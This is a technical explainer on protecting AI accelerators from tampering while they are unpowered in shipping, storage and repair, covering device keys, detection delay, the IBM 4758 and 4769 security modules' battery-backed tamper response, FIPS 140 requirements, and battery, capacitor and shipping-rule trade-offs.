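# Tamper response for AI accelerators that are switched off in shipping, storage and repair

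## What changes when an accelerator has no power

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of them at once. Few companies can make them, which is why governments and researchers keep proposing to use the hardware to check or restrict what its owners do with it. These schemes need some assurance that nobody has tampered with the chips. A running accelerator could in principle use sensors to detect tampering. When it is switched off for shipping, storage or repair, its circuits have no power, so they cannot sense an intrusion, erase a secret or send a warning.

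*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes many uses for governable hardware, most of which serve one of four purposes. Proving location means showing roughly where a chip is, for instance by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. Verifying workloads means supporting a developer's claim about a computation, such as how much computing went into training a model, without exposing the model. Enforcing limits on use means making the chip stop or slow down when it has no valid licence or passes an agreed threshold. Protecting secrets means keeping model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, readable only on approved devices.

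Some of these purposes are closer to practice than others. Many usage limits would depend on counting operations on the chip, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates as still needing research and development. Checking location is closer to becoming law. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee version quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic audits, and would not in itself require anyone to protect a chip packed in a crate.

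Location proofs, workload claims and protected weights all depend on a device key, a secret unique to each accelerator that it uses to prove it is genuine. Anyone who copies the key can sign the same statements from another machine. Limits on use also depend on the circuits that count and stop the work, and someone who alters those circuits may not need the key.

### The accelerator package and its security features

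The accelerator package is the sealed unit that holds the compute dies (the silicon that does the arithmetic) and, next to them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Server makers receive it soldered or socketed to a circuit board. HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip* reports that each package in NVIDIA's Rubin generation, now in full production, has 288 GB of memory and two dies, each about as large as chip-printing equipment can print in one exposure. NVIDIA sells the packages in racks of 72.

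NVIDIA's white paper on the two preceding generations, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes three layers of security. Each GPU has a key fixed in fuses on the die. When the GPU starts, a small trusted circuit called the root of trust checks that key and lets only firmware signed by NVIDIA run, a process called secure boot. Hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The last layer is attestation, in which the device signs a statement of its identity and state, and someone outside it checks that statement before trusting the device with confidential work.

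Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" within the scope of this protection, such as fitting a recorder between the GPU and the rest of the server to read the traffic. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and they describe no intrusion sensor and no way to erase the fused key. (Other makers may do more or less; the white paper covers only NVIDIA.) They write that hardware vendors give buyers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping, but the mechanisms in the paper support a narrower assurance. A counterfeit without a genuine key would fail the checks, as would a GPU with altered firmware. A GPU whose key somebody has copied would pass. A genuine GPU on a board with an unwanted extra component would probably pass too, because the checks cover the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration, but not the wiring around it.

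Better protection is still at the planning stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for data centres that expect attacks by nation states, advises buyers to include tamper protection in their accelerator contracts. It warns that chip makers must design such features into chips before finalising them for manufacture. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a tamper-resistant GPU module among its proposed research projects.

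### Why some keys outlast the power

A fuse on a chip is a tiny conducting link. To store a bit, the factory either breaks the link by driving enough current through it or leaves it intact. An antifuse starts disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Both store the bit in the physical state of the material, so it persists without power.

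To destroy a fused key, a circuit must break every link the factory left whole, so that all the bits read the same. This takes a source of current and working logic to direct it. An unpowered package has neither, but an attacker who can image the links may be able to read the key without switching anything on.

Volatile memory, by contrast, loses its contents without power, normally within seconds, though deep cold slows the process. Static memory, the usual kind on a processor die, stores each bit in a pair of tiny amplifiers that hold each other in one of two states only while they have power. HBM stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away unless a circuit keeps renewing it. A reset also destroys the keys that protect a customer's session on an NVIDIA GPU, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. An accelerator in a crate therefore holds little or nothing of its last user's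 work. An attacker could still steal the device key and anything else the maker stored permanently, or corrupt the hardware.

If a key survives an unpowered interval (any period when the package has no electricity), no ordinary circuit can erase it during that interval. But if the key is lost when the power goes off, it cannot identify the unit afterwards. One solution is standby power, a small energy source, usually a battery, that keeps the sensors and key memory running while the main supply is off. Hardware security modules (HSMs), the tamper-protected computers in which banks and other organisations store and use cryptographic keys, carry batteries for this reason.

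### Evidence, detection and response

Suppose someone drills into a sealed enclosure around an accelerator. The hole is tamper evidence, a physical trace that an inspector can find later. If a fine conducting track runs through the enclosure wall, the drill may cut the track, making its resistance jump. A circuit that measures the jump performs tamper detection. If the circuit then automatically erases the device key or permanently disables the chip, that is tamper response. Engineers call the deliberate erasure of keys and other secrets zeroization.

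Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing on a powered unit close to a millisecond. Without power, the drill still cuts the track, but no circuit measures the cut or triggers a response. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name this as a general weakness of electronic safeguards, which may lapse whenever the hardware has no power. A circuit can measure the cut when power returns, unless the attacker has already bridged the gap, and a month without power leaves plenty of time for careful repairs.

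### Shipping, storage and downtime

O'Gara and colleagues list reboots, shipping and shelf time as the periods that an offline power source would have to cover, but they don't say how long each lasts. Rough figures have to come from ordinary logistics, and they vary a lot.

Shipping takes days by air and several weeks by sea. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Carriers, freight workers and customs officers also handle it. The server manufacturer will normally switch the accelerator on for testing, which ends one unpowered interval and starts another, so a check under power is practical at least once on the route.

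US authorities secretly put trackers into selected shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were bound for China, according to a Reuters investigation reported by Fortune (2025). People in the server supply chain told the reporters that the trackers were usually in the packaging but in one 2024 case were inside the servers themselves, according to I-Connect007. Dell, whose shipments were among those named, said it did not know of any such government programme. The trackers were for law enforcement, but a hostile party with the same access to the shipments could have put something else in the servers.

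Storage lasts from a few weeks to many months. New units wait for a building to get electricity or cooling, and spares wait for something to break. Cost limits storage time to some extent. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of around three years, so one left on a shelf for a year loses much of its value. Spares are the exception and may be stored for far longer. Warehouse staff have access throughout, often with few other people around, and the owner has access too.

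Downtime covers any interruption after installation, from a reboot of a few seconds to a repair that sends the board back to its maker for weeks. Data-centre technicians and repair contractors handle the unit during that time, but for governance the most important person is often the operator. A government that limits computing has to worry about the owner of the chips, who can unplug a machine at any time and for any length of time, whereas users of confidential computing worry about outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues note, in discussing licences, that powering off a chip could allow tampering with the mechanism. Better freight security can't prevent this, because the operator can cut the power on purpose.

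### What unhurried access gives an attacker

Reading secrets is the most damaging possibility, because the harm can outlast the device. According to a talk description from BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can copy its design and take the secrets stored on it. The tools are laboratory instruments, such as scanning electron microscopes, which make images of a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can cut or add material on a finished die. Both are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Such an attack may ruin the chip, but an attacker who wants only the key can accept the loss and use the key in other hardware. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identify this as a weakness in current methods of monitoring chip location, since a timed, signed reply can be trusted only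 if the key that signed it has stayed secret.

An attacker can modify an accelerator's parts and leave it working. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against such glitches, the check can wrongly pass. The glitch needs a running chip, but the attacker can solder the circuit that produces it onto the board while the power and all sensors are off. Such rework also happens outside laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that took consumer graphics cards apart and rebuilt them for AI work in data centres.

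If an attacker swaps the unit for another, attestation should expose a substitute that has no genuine key. But a genuine substitute, perhaps a worn unit or one the attacker has already opened, passes unless the buyer compares its identity with the one the factory recorded for that order.

A thief or smuggler can divert a unit without tampering with it, by sending it intact to another buyer, so a sensor in the enclosure would detect nothing even with a full battery. Diversion is also the threat whose scale is best documented. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with wide uncertainty because investigators can count only the cases they detect. Ordinary attestation does not help much, because it establishes which GPU is responding and in what state, but not its physical location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates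 for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

### Detection delay

How much harm an intrusion does depends partly on how long it stays unknown. Detection delay is the time from an intrusion until a party able to act on it learns of it. When an unpowered unit has to discover the intrusion for itself, the delay has three parts:

$$D = t_{\text{power-up}} + t_{\text{measure}} + t_{\text{report}}$$

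The first term is the wait until power returns. The second is the time the power-up check takes, which covers the measurements and proofs a unit makes before it is allowed to work. The third is the time until the result reaches someone who can respond, such as the buyer, the manufacturer or a regulator.

If someone opens a unit on the third day of a six-week interval between checks, the next check is 39 days away. The check itself might take a minute, and the result might travel over a network in seconds. A sensor a thousand times faster would save less than a minute, while switching the unit on a fortnight earlier, say on arrival at the warehouse, would save 14 days. For a unit in transit or storage, the wait for the next check is nearly always much longer than the time needed to run it and report the result, so the schedule of checks matters more than the speed of the electronics.

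The second term can still grow if the first check misses something. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine that runs for months may not repeat it until it restarts.

If the operator is the suspect, a tamper warning has to reach someone else. Some AI developers want to cut their most sensitive machines off from outside networks, in which case someone has to physically carry the result of a tamper check out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one goes missing. That works for a machine in service, but a unit in a crate sends no signal whether or not anyone has touched it, so a missing signal becomes suspicious only after the date on which the unit should have been running. To know that date and whom to ask, the investigator needs a custody record, which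 is an auditable account of who held the unit, and where, at every moment. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, the old way of keeping track was to send employees with a shipment from the factory to the customer, checking off each sealed crate as they went.

An inspector who notices a broken seal in the warehouse can shorten the delay between tampering and detection, even while the accelerator is off. But a smuggled accelerator may be switched on in a building whose owner never connects it to anyone who would check it. The delay then has no upper limit unless someone notices that the accelerator never arrived.

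## How hardware security modules stay protected while unplugged

The IBM 4769 is a hardware security module on a small card that plugs into a server. Customers use it to sign documents and process payments, and it protects the keys for that work. Two lithium coin cells on the card power its alarm circuits and key memory whenever the server is off or the card is being shipped to a customer. IBM has published the card's limits in unusual detail, so it is a good example for studying what standby power does and what its drawbacks are.

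### From the mesh to the memory

The design goes back to an earlier card, the IBM 4758, released in August 1997. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes how IBM built it. The engineers wrapped the electronics in flexible sheets carrying several layers of fine conductors. A thin flat cable comes out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole. They then embedded the package in a potting compound, a resin that sets around the parts. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the compound, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly cut the compound without damaging them too.

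A monitoring circuit checks the conductors for breaks, short circuits and changes in resistance, and erases the keys if it detects any of these.

The keys are in static memory, which a small battery can sustain for years. This memory needs power to hold data, so it is also easy to erase. On the 4758, the alarm circuit connects the memory's power pin to ground, which engineers call crowbarring. It also disconnects the data, address and control lines so that stray current can't enter through them and preserve the data. Erasing the keys this way takes very little energy and works even if the card's processor has stopped.

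IBM's *Non-Proprietary Security Policy* for the 4769 (2021) describes a dedicated memory chip for the most valuable secrets. The card actively clears this chip in less than a millisecond, though the glossary gives the time more loosely as "within milliseconds". A separate tamper controller handles the triggers.

The battery-backed memory can be tiny. On the 4758 it held 8.5 kilobytes, according to *Trusting Trusted Hardware* (Smith and Austel, 1998), while the card's software sat in a megabyte of flash memory that a tamper event did not erase. Designers can protect larger secrets by encrypting them in flash and keeping only the key in the battery-backed memory, so that erasing the key makes the secrets unreadable.

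The batteries are in a separate holder outside the 4769's protected enclosure, so an attacker can remove them, but this erases the keys just as the alarm would have. Cutting the power therefore helps the attacker only if the memory can be made to keep its contents without power.

The IBM 4758's designers guarded against several conditions that can make memory keep its data despite an attempt to erase it. Static memory that is cold enough keeps its data even with its power pin shorted to ground, so a temperature sensor triggered erasure before the card got that cold. Ionizing radiation can have the same effect, and the card had a sensor for that too. A bit that holds the same value for a very long time can also leave a lasting imprint in the memory cell, so the card's software inverted the stored data from time to time. That software couldn't run while the card was unplugged, so the inversion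 presumably stopped during storage, when the same bits could sit in the same cells for years.

### A key that is also the evidence

In the last step of manufacture, the 4758 generates a key pair from an internal source of randomness. The private key stays in the battery-backed memory. The card exports the public key, and IBM signs a certificate confirming that it belongs to a genuine card. The 4769 also leaves the factory with a certified device key. IBM's *IBM 4769 PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor Installation Manual* (2021) explains that the card uses this key to sign test messages, which confirm that the card is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

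A customer who receives the card checks one of these signatures against the certificate. If the signature is valid, the private key is still in the memory. Any trigger would have erased the key, so none can have fired since the factory. NVIDIA's fused keys cannot prove that a card was left intact in transit, because they survive an intrusion.

Smith and Weingart list the assumptions behind the proof. The card must have been genuine and intact when it made the key, and nobody else can have known the key at that point. The cryptography must still be sound, and the card's own operation must not have leaked the key since. The sensors must have detected whatever the attacker did. On this last assumption, Smith and Weingart acknowledge that no provably tamper-proof system exists, and they describe physical security as a race between defender and attacker.

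Installing the key at the factory means the card must be shipped under stricter conditions. A card without a key could travel in any weather, since it would have nothing to erase, and the customer could set it up on arrival. IBM's designers accepted the stricter conditions because somebody could alter a keyless card on the way, and the customer would then load keys into a compromised card. A customer who worries that IBM might have kept a copy of the factory key can have the 4758 generate a new pair after delivery. The card uses its old private key to sign a certificate for the new public key, then deletes the old private key.

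Smith and Austel list two requirements behind this design. The card must be protected against tampering from the moment it leaves the factory until the end of its life, and nobody should have to rely on physical inspection to tell a tampered card from a good one. The designers feared that an expert could open a card, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. Even if the tampering left visible traces, the person unpacking the card would probably lack the skill to find them. The manufacturer might have the skill but not want to be liable for a wrong verdict. The user may also be the attacker, in which case nobody should trust the user's report. This last reason applies directly to AI chips whose operator is under suspicion.

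A missing signature is much weaker evidence than a valid one, because the card may have erased its key in response to an attack, low temperature or a mistake while changing the battery. Smith and Weingart considered ways to revive cards that had erased themselves by accident, and concluded that the problem is basically unsolvable because an attacker can study every part of an erased card and build a convincing copy. They still designed a revival procedure that would mark the card's new certificate as belonging to a revived device, but the team supporting the product decided not to offer it.

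The 4769 follows the same policy. It cannot finish starting up without the secrets in its protected memory, so erasing them makes it permanently useless. A special command, which needs IBM's cooperation and works on only one card, can also trigger the tamper response deliberately and destroy every secret on the card.

The card erases its key quickly, but it has only wired connections, so it can't send an alert from inside a crate. An administrator typically finds out when the card fails to start. The battery therefore doesn't shorten the detection delay, but it lets the card respond without waiting for power-up. In the earlier example of a break-in 39 days before the next check, the card would erase the key on the day of the break-in.

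### What sets off the alarm

IBM's security policy distinguishes hard tamper events, which erase the keys, from soft ones, which hold the card in reset until conditions return to normal. The battery warning is a separate category, and the installation manual specifies its threshold.

| Condition | Card resets or warns, key survives | Card erases its key for good |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | – | Any break or short circuit |
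| Low temperature | Below 0°C (±2) | Below −38°C (±3) |
| High temperature | Above 83°C (±2) | Above 90°C (±2) |
| 5 V supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| 3.3 V supply | – | Above 4.2 V |
| Battery | Warning below 2.75 V | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Tamper controller | – | Any attempt to change its software configuration |

The card also has a sensor that detects when someone removes it from the server. Once triggered, the sensor stays set until the card has handled the event. The card treats removal as a warning, and the software running on it can then determine how severe the response should be. That seems sensible, because removal happens in every legitimate repair as well as in many attacks.

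The low-temperature limit causes the most trouble in shipping. IBM allows the card to travel at temperatures down to −34°C. The hard trigger is nominally at −38°C, but its tolerance is 3°C, so a particular card might erase itself at −35°C. A shipment within IBM's limits could therefore come within 1°C of destroying the product. The margin is much wider at the hot end, where the shipping limit is 60°C and the trigger could not fire below 88°C.

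IBM warns about the cold in aircraft cargo holds and parked vehicles, and recommends shipping the card in its original packaging. This includes foam, a desiccant, an antistatic bag and bags of isothermal gel, which the sender should first keep at room temperature for a while. The gel slows the card's cooling, so it can protect the card for a few hours on a freezing airfield but probably not for a week in an unheated warehouse. IBM sets a much stricter lower limit for storage than for shipping, at 1°C.

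A designer can't freely lower the trigger temperature to make shipping easier. The trigger exists because cold memory retains its data, and a lower setting would also let an attacker cool the memory further without setting it off. How far the temperature can safely be lowered depends on the memory chip, and IBM does not explain in its documents how it chose −38°C.

The 4769 has no X-ray sensor, according to the transport chapter of IBM's manual, so a baggage scanner presumably won't trigger its tamper response. Smith and Weingart had included a radiation sensor in the earlier 4758 because radiation could interfere with erasure. The documents don't explain the difference. IBM may have found another defence in the two decades between the cards, or may have decided that losing cards to routine scans was the greater risk.

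### How long the coin cells last

The time a battery can support the card is roughly its capacity divided by the current the card draws from it:

$$t = \frac{C}{I}$$

The 4769 uses two Renata CR2477 cells. IBM states neither their capacity nor the standby current, so the following figures are illustrative. A cell of this size typically holds about 1,000 milliampere-hours (mAh). At a standby current of 10 microamps (µA), one cell would last 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. At 50 µA, it would last 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years.

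IBM lists the battery supply as nominally 3.0 V, the voltage of a single lithium cell, so the two cells probably share the load. That would double the times to about 23 and 4.6 years. The 23-year figure ignores aging and self-discharge, and the alarm fires before the cells are completely empty. Time in a running server may drain the cells very little, because the 4758's alarm circuits ran on the battery only while the card had no other power, and the 4769 probably works similarly.

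On these assumptions, six weeks in transit at 50 µA uses about 50 mAh, a twentieth of one cell. Two years on a shelf at the same current uses about 880 mAh, most of one cell. Battery life therefore matters mainly for spares and for stock that takes a long time to sell.

IBM's installation manual, from February 2021, puts the limit for a dead battery at 2.0 V, but its security policy, from December of that year, lists a battery below 2.4 V among the hard-tamper triggers. An owner should plan around 2.4 V, since relying on the lower figure would ruin the card if it is wrong. This leaves 0.35 V between the low-battery warning and the loss of the key. Lithium coin cells hold a nearly constant voltage for most of their life and then drop quickly, so the warning may come late. It is also visible only when the card is in a running server, where software can check the battery's status, so anyone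 who stores these cards for years needs to schedule battery replacements by date.

The memory must stay powered while the cells are replaced. A technician takes the card out of the server and connects it by USB cable to a machine that is switched on. A green light on the card shows that it is receiving power. The technician then peels off a protective label, takes out the old cells, and inserts the new ones one at a time with the correct polarity. Finally, the technician puts the label back, unplugs the cable, and returns the card to the server for its startup tests. If the cable comes loose while the cells are out, the card erases its keys and permanently stops working.

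IBM sells no kit for this job, and only one brand of cell fits the holder. The procedure also depends on the USB connector, which IBM describes elsewhere in the manual as being for development use only and not for customers. Someone looking after a handful of cards could manage this without difficulty, but it would be harder in a warehouse with thousands of units, where a careless mistake could destroy any one of them.

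### What the standards ask of a module that is off

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) certifies cryptographic modules under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four security levels, Level 4 being the highest. The 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, under the first version of the standard. The 4769 earned Level 4 under the second version, FIPS 140-2, in November 2021.

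NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021) now has the status "Historical". NIST had planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list after 21 September 2026, the last day agencies could choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems, so the status does not mean that anyone found a flaw in the card. A US agency buying a module for a new system now needs one with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. IBM's newer card, the 4770, needs its own certificate.

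FIPS 140-3 is stricter about the environment. *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024), a comparison by the testing laboratory atsec, notes that a Level 3 module must either have environmental failure protection or undergo environmental failure testing. A module with the protection has circuits that sense abnormal temperature or voltage and then shut it down or erase its secrets. A module that undergoes testing instead needs no such sensors, because a laboratory checks that these conditions do not compromise it. Level 4 modules must have the protection and a defence against faults induced by an attacker.

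A test result still applies when the module is off, at least over the range of conditions the laboratory tried, but sensing needs electricity. A Level 4 module that keeps readable keys while unplugged will therefore normally need a battery or an equivalent power source.

NIST's 2009 draft of FIPS 140-3 required Level 3 modules with doors or removable covers to keep their tamper response circuits operational as long as the module contained critical secrets, although NIST later adopted a different text. The draft made no exception for modules without power. A designer could meet the rule by supplying standby power or by ensuring that an unpowered module contained no readable secrets.

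The draft also stated that tamper detection and response are not substitutes for tamper evidence. The 4769's metal enclosure provides some evidence by showing scratches and dents. Smith and Weingart's doubts about inspection are a reason not to depend on such marks, but this kind of evidence costs almost nothing and is still available when the battery is flat.

On 20 November 2026, NIST added item 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing", to its guidance on applying FIPS 140-3. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists only the item's title, so it is unclear from the announcement whether a laboratory must test a module with its main power off. Anyone designing a module for long storage should check this in the guidance itself before setting the module's temperature limits.

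### The case against batteries

Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, reviewed several battery-backed enclosures and argued that engineers should put more effort into replacing them, because a battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out extended storage and complicates shipping. They also argued that a monitor that has to run for years on a battery uses too little power to make sensitive measurements.

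IBM's figures support some of these complaints more than others. The complaint about storage holds if the standby current is tens of microamps, but at 10 µA a pair of coin cells could outlast the useful life of most electronics. In shipping, the battery drain is trivial and the main difficulty is temperature. A better battery would not remove that difficulty, because it comes partly from the alarm and partly from the memory the alarm protects. Every battery change also risks destroying a working unit.

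A bigger battery does less to answer the objection about sensitivity. A current of 50 µA at 3 V supplies 150 µW, which has to maintain the memory and run the sensors. A circuit can detect a broken or shorted conductor with that much power, but measuring tiny changes across a whole enclosure takes amplifiers and converters that normally need far more. A designer could switch them on briefly every few minutes, but that would leave gaps between measurements. If the monitor detects only breaks and shorts, an attacker may be able to insert a very fine probe between the conductors without being detected.

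Obermaier and Immler prefer enclosures that act as physical unclonable functions (PUFs), structures whose random manufacturing variations yield a value that nobody can practically copy. The device measures its enclosure when power returns, so it needs no battery while unplugged. It can also measure much more precisely on mains power than on a battery.

Even so, they acknowledge that batteries allow instant detection and response. A monitor that is always on can detect an intruder before they have time to repair the damage. It can also detect an attack that leaves no damage. An attacker who chills a 4769 to −50°C and warms it up again may leave the enclosure unchanged, so a measurement at the next power-up could find nothing wrong, but the card will already have erased its keys. Conventional keys also need this kind of protection, because detecting an intrusion at the next power-up is too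 late if the attacker has already copied a key out of memory.

A designer can combine a coarse battery-powered monitor with a precise measurement at each power-up. The monitor would then only need to detect attacks that an intruder could finish and conceal before the power came back.

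## Deciding whether an accelerator should carry standby power

Coin cells like those in an IBM 4769 could power the same kind of alarm on an AI accelerator, but they are harder to fit there. An accelerator gives off around a kilowatt of heat. Petrie and Aarne put NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 at up to 1,200 W. Memory, power regulators and cooling hardware fill most of the space around the accelerator.

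A battery would also add little protection to NVIDIA's current accelerator design, because an attacker could cut the battery wire to stop the sensors and the device key, which is stored in fuses, would survive. An accelerator protected like the 4769 would need its key in battery-backed memory. That memory would probably be on a small companion chip, because the transistors on a leading-edge compute die tend to leak too much current for a coin cell. The companion chip, the accelerator and the wires between them would have to be inside one mesh, because an attacker could otherwise tap the wires or move the companion chip to another board. The battery could stay outside the mesh.

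Suitable companion chips already exist. The DS3660, a tamper controller sold for card readers and cash machines, typically draws 4 µA from its battery while it holds keys and monitors its sensors, according to eeNews Europe's *Security manager IC with 1024 bytes of nonimprinting memory*. An external mesh would draw additional current, for example 3 µA for a 1-megohm conducting loop across 3 V. The estimates below use 4 µA as the low case and 50 µA as the high case.

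### Inside the package

A battery under the package lid could protect the unit from the day the packaging plant seals it, and an attacker could not disconnect it without opening the package. This position offers the most protection but is the hardest to engineer.

Soldering is the first obstacle to putting a battery in the accelerator's package. Server makers usually attach packages by reflow, heating the whole board in an oven until the solder melts, at a peak of roughly 245°C. According to Panasonic, the lithium in a coin cell melts at about 180°C and the separator between its electrodes at about 165°C, so reflow can make the cell leak, burst or catch fire. A package that fits into a socket doesn't have to go through the oven.

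Solid-state cells, which have no liquid electrolyte, can survive reflow soldering. Maxell's *Ceramic Packaged All-solid-state Batteries* (2024) describes an 8 milliampere-hour (mAh) cell that lost no capacity after reflow at 245°C. But at 4 mm high, the cell is too tall to sit beside HBM stacks less than 1 mm high, because the cooling plate has to lie flat across the stacks and dies. TDK makes a solid-state cell only 1.1 mm high, which might fit in a recess in the lid. It stores 0.1 mAh, enough for 25 hours at 4 µA, or about 12 hours if the circuit needs 3 V and a converter has to raise the cell's 1.4 V. TDK rates it only to 80°C, which is probably too low for use beside a working compute die.

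Heat shortens the life even of cells that can tolerate it. In Maxell's accelerated test at 60°C, the solid-state cell kept 90% of its capacity for 100 days, compared with 10 days for a lithium-ion coin cell. Maxell predicts a life of around 20 years. But an accelerator may run hotter than 60°C for three years or more, and nobody can replace a cell under the lid.

The tamper response must also get through soldering without being triggered. IBM's card erases its key above 90°C, and a package with a similar trigger would erase its key during soldering. The maker could disarm the temperature sensor for this step or install the key afterwards. Either choice weakens protection between the packaging plant and the server maker, and protecting the package on that journey was the main reason to put the battery in it.

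### On the board or in the tray

The circuit board has room for a much larger cell. Panasonic Energy's *BR2477A* (2024) lists a 3 V coin cell with a capacity of 1,000 mAh and an operating range of −40°C to +125°C. At 4 µA, it would in theory last 28.5 years. Self-discharge, which Panasonic puts at 0.5% a year at 20°C for this family of cells, cuts this to about 25 years, and prolonged heat would shorten it further. The cell is 24.5 mm across and 7.7 mm high, so it would have to go near the edge of the board.

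A technician has to fit the coin cell after the board has been through the reflow oven. Panasonic Energy prohibits reflow soldering for its rechargeable coin cells and says the body must stay below 85°C, or 125°C for heat-resistant types (*Do you have recommended soldering conditions for Coin type Rechargeable Lithium Batteries?*). Welded metal tabs or a holder let the technician attach the cell without overheating it. A newer option is a 35 mAh solid-state coin cell that comes with its own terminals, described in CNX Software's *Maxell PSB2032 35 mAh all-solid-state coin cell battery targets industrial IoT devices* (2025). It would run a 4 µA circuit for a year, and the accelerator could recharge it whenever the main power was on.

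A battery on the board is easy to reach, so anyone with a pair of cutters could erase the key and disable the unit. This risk may matter more to insurers and customers than to security engineers.

A tray is the removable drawer in a server rack that holds several accelerators and their host processors. A mesh around the whole tray would also protect the wiring between components, which attestation does not check, and would let the designer use a bigger battery and keep it away from the heat. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to develop, because they need less adaptation to each accelerator. They also note that an attacker who defeats one enclosure gets several accelerators, that a larger enclosure has more surface in which to find a flaw, and that every added part raises the chance that something inside will need repair. They suggest including spare accelerators so that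 a tray can keep working after a few failures without being opened.

Cooling also has to cross the tray's boundary. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne propose passing the air through a metallised foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio measurements to detect changes in the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled tray could keep its own sealed loop and pass the heat to an outside loop at the tray's wall.

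A tray battery can't protect accelerators before they are installed in a tray, and this is the largest gap in its coverage. Accelerators travel from the packaging plant to the server maker as loose parts, and spares may stay loose for years. Repair creates another gap, because a technician who opens the tray sets off the alarm unless someone has authorised the work first.

### In the crate

A battery in the shipping crate could power a light sensor, a tracker or a mesh in the crate's lining. This requires no change to the accelerator, and the shipper can recharge and reuse the battery. However, it protects the accelerator only until unpacking, and a thief who lifts the accelerator out leaves the sensor behind. The crate's electronics also cannot erase a key inside the accelerator unless a cable connects them to it.

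The crate could power each accelerator's alarm circuit through a cable for the whole trip. The accelerator would then need only enough stored energy to last the minutes between unpacking and installation, but if installation were delayed, the buyer would lose a key. Most shippers would do better to use the crate to provide evidence of tampering and protect the key with something closer to the chip.

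### Transport rules for lithium cells

Transport law is a fairly small obstacle if the battery is a coin cell already installed in the equipment. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Lithium cells and batteries*, every cell type must pass a set of United Nations safety tests. Less strict rules then apply to non-rechargeable lithium metal cells with up to 1 g of lithium and rechargeable lithium-ion cells of up to 20 watt-hours. A 1,000 mAh coin cell contains about 0.3 g of lithium. The cells in one package sent by air may weigh up to 5 kg in total. A full rack of 72 accelerators, each with two of Panasonic's large coin cells, would carry 1.1 kg of cells, which is well within the limit.

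Packages that contain only button cells installed in equipment, including on circuit boards, do not need the lithium battery mark. A similar exemption for other small cells is limited to four cells per package, but the US regulator, PHMSA, has confirmed in a letter that this limit does not apply to button cells installed in equipment. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) lists a clarification of exclusions from the four-cell limit among the revisions in its 2027 battery manual, so a shipper should check the new text before relying on the exemption.

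IATA's *Battery Guidance Document* (2025) recommends that rechargeable lithium-ion cells installed inside equipment be charged to no more than 30% of capacity when they go by air. At that charge, Maxell's 8 mAh cell would provide 25 days of standby at 4 µA instead of 83, and might run out in a customs warehouse. For most lithium-ion cells packed alongside equipment, the 30% limit is mandatory from 1 January 2026.

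Replacement cells are harder to ship than installed ones. Airlines may not carry loose lithium metal cells as cargo on passenger aircraft without special approval. US rules allow up to two spare sets in the same package as the equipment, so a maker could ship replacements with each unit. IATA's guidance has a separate exemption for a crate tracker that is in use during the trip, contains no more than 1 g of lithium or 20 watt-hours, and cannot overheat dangerously or interfere with the aircraft's systems.

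### Capacitors for short gaps

A capacitor stores charge without the chemistry that makes lithium cells hazardous. It can supply a steady current *I* for a time

$$t = \frac{C \, \Delta V}{I}$$

where *C* is its capacitance and Δ*V* is how far its voltage can fall before the circuit stops working. Eaton sells a coin-sized supercapacitor of 1 farad. If the circuit tolerates a drop of 1 V and draws 4 µA, the capacitor lasts 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. Eaton treats a fall to 70% of the original capacitance as the end of the part's life, which leaves two days. These figures ignore leakage inside the capacitor. If that also came to 4 µA, it would halve them.

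| Energy source | Height | Time at 4 µA | Time at 50 µA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDK solid-state cell, 0.1 mAh | 1.1 mm | 25 hours | 2 hours |
| Eaton supercapacitor, 1 F, 1 V drop | 6.7 mm | 2.9 days | 5.6 hours |
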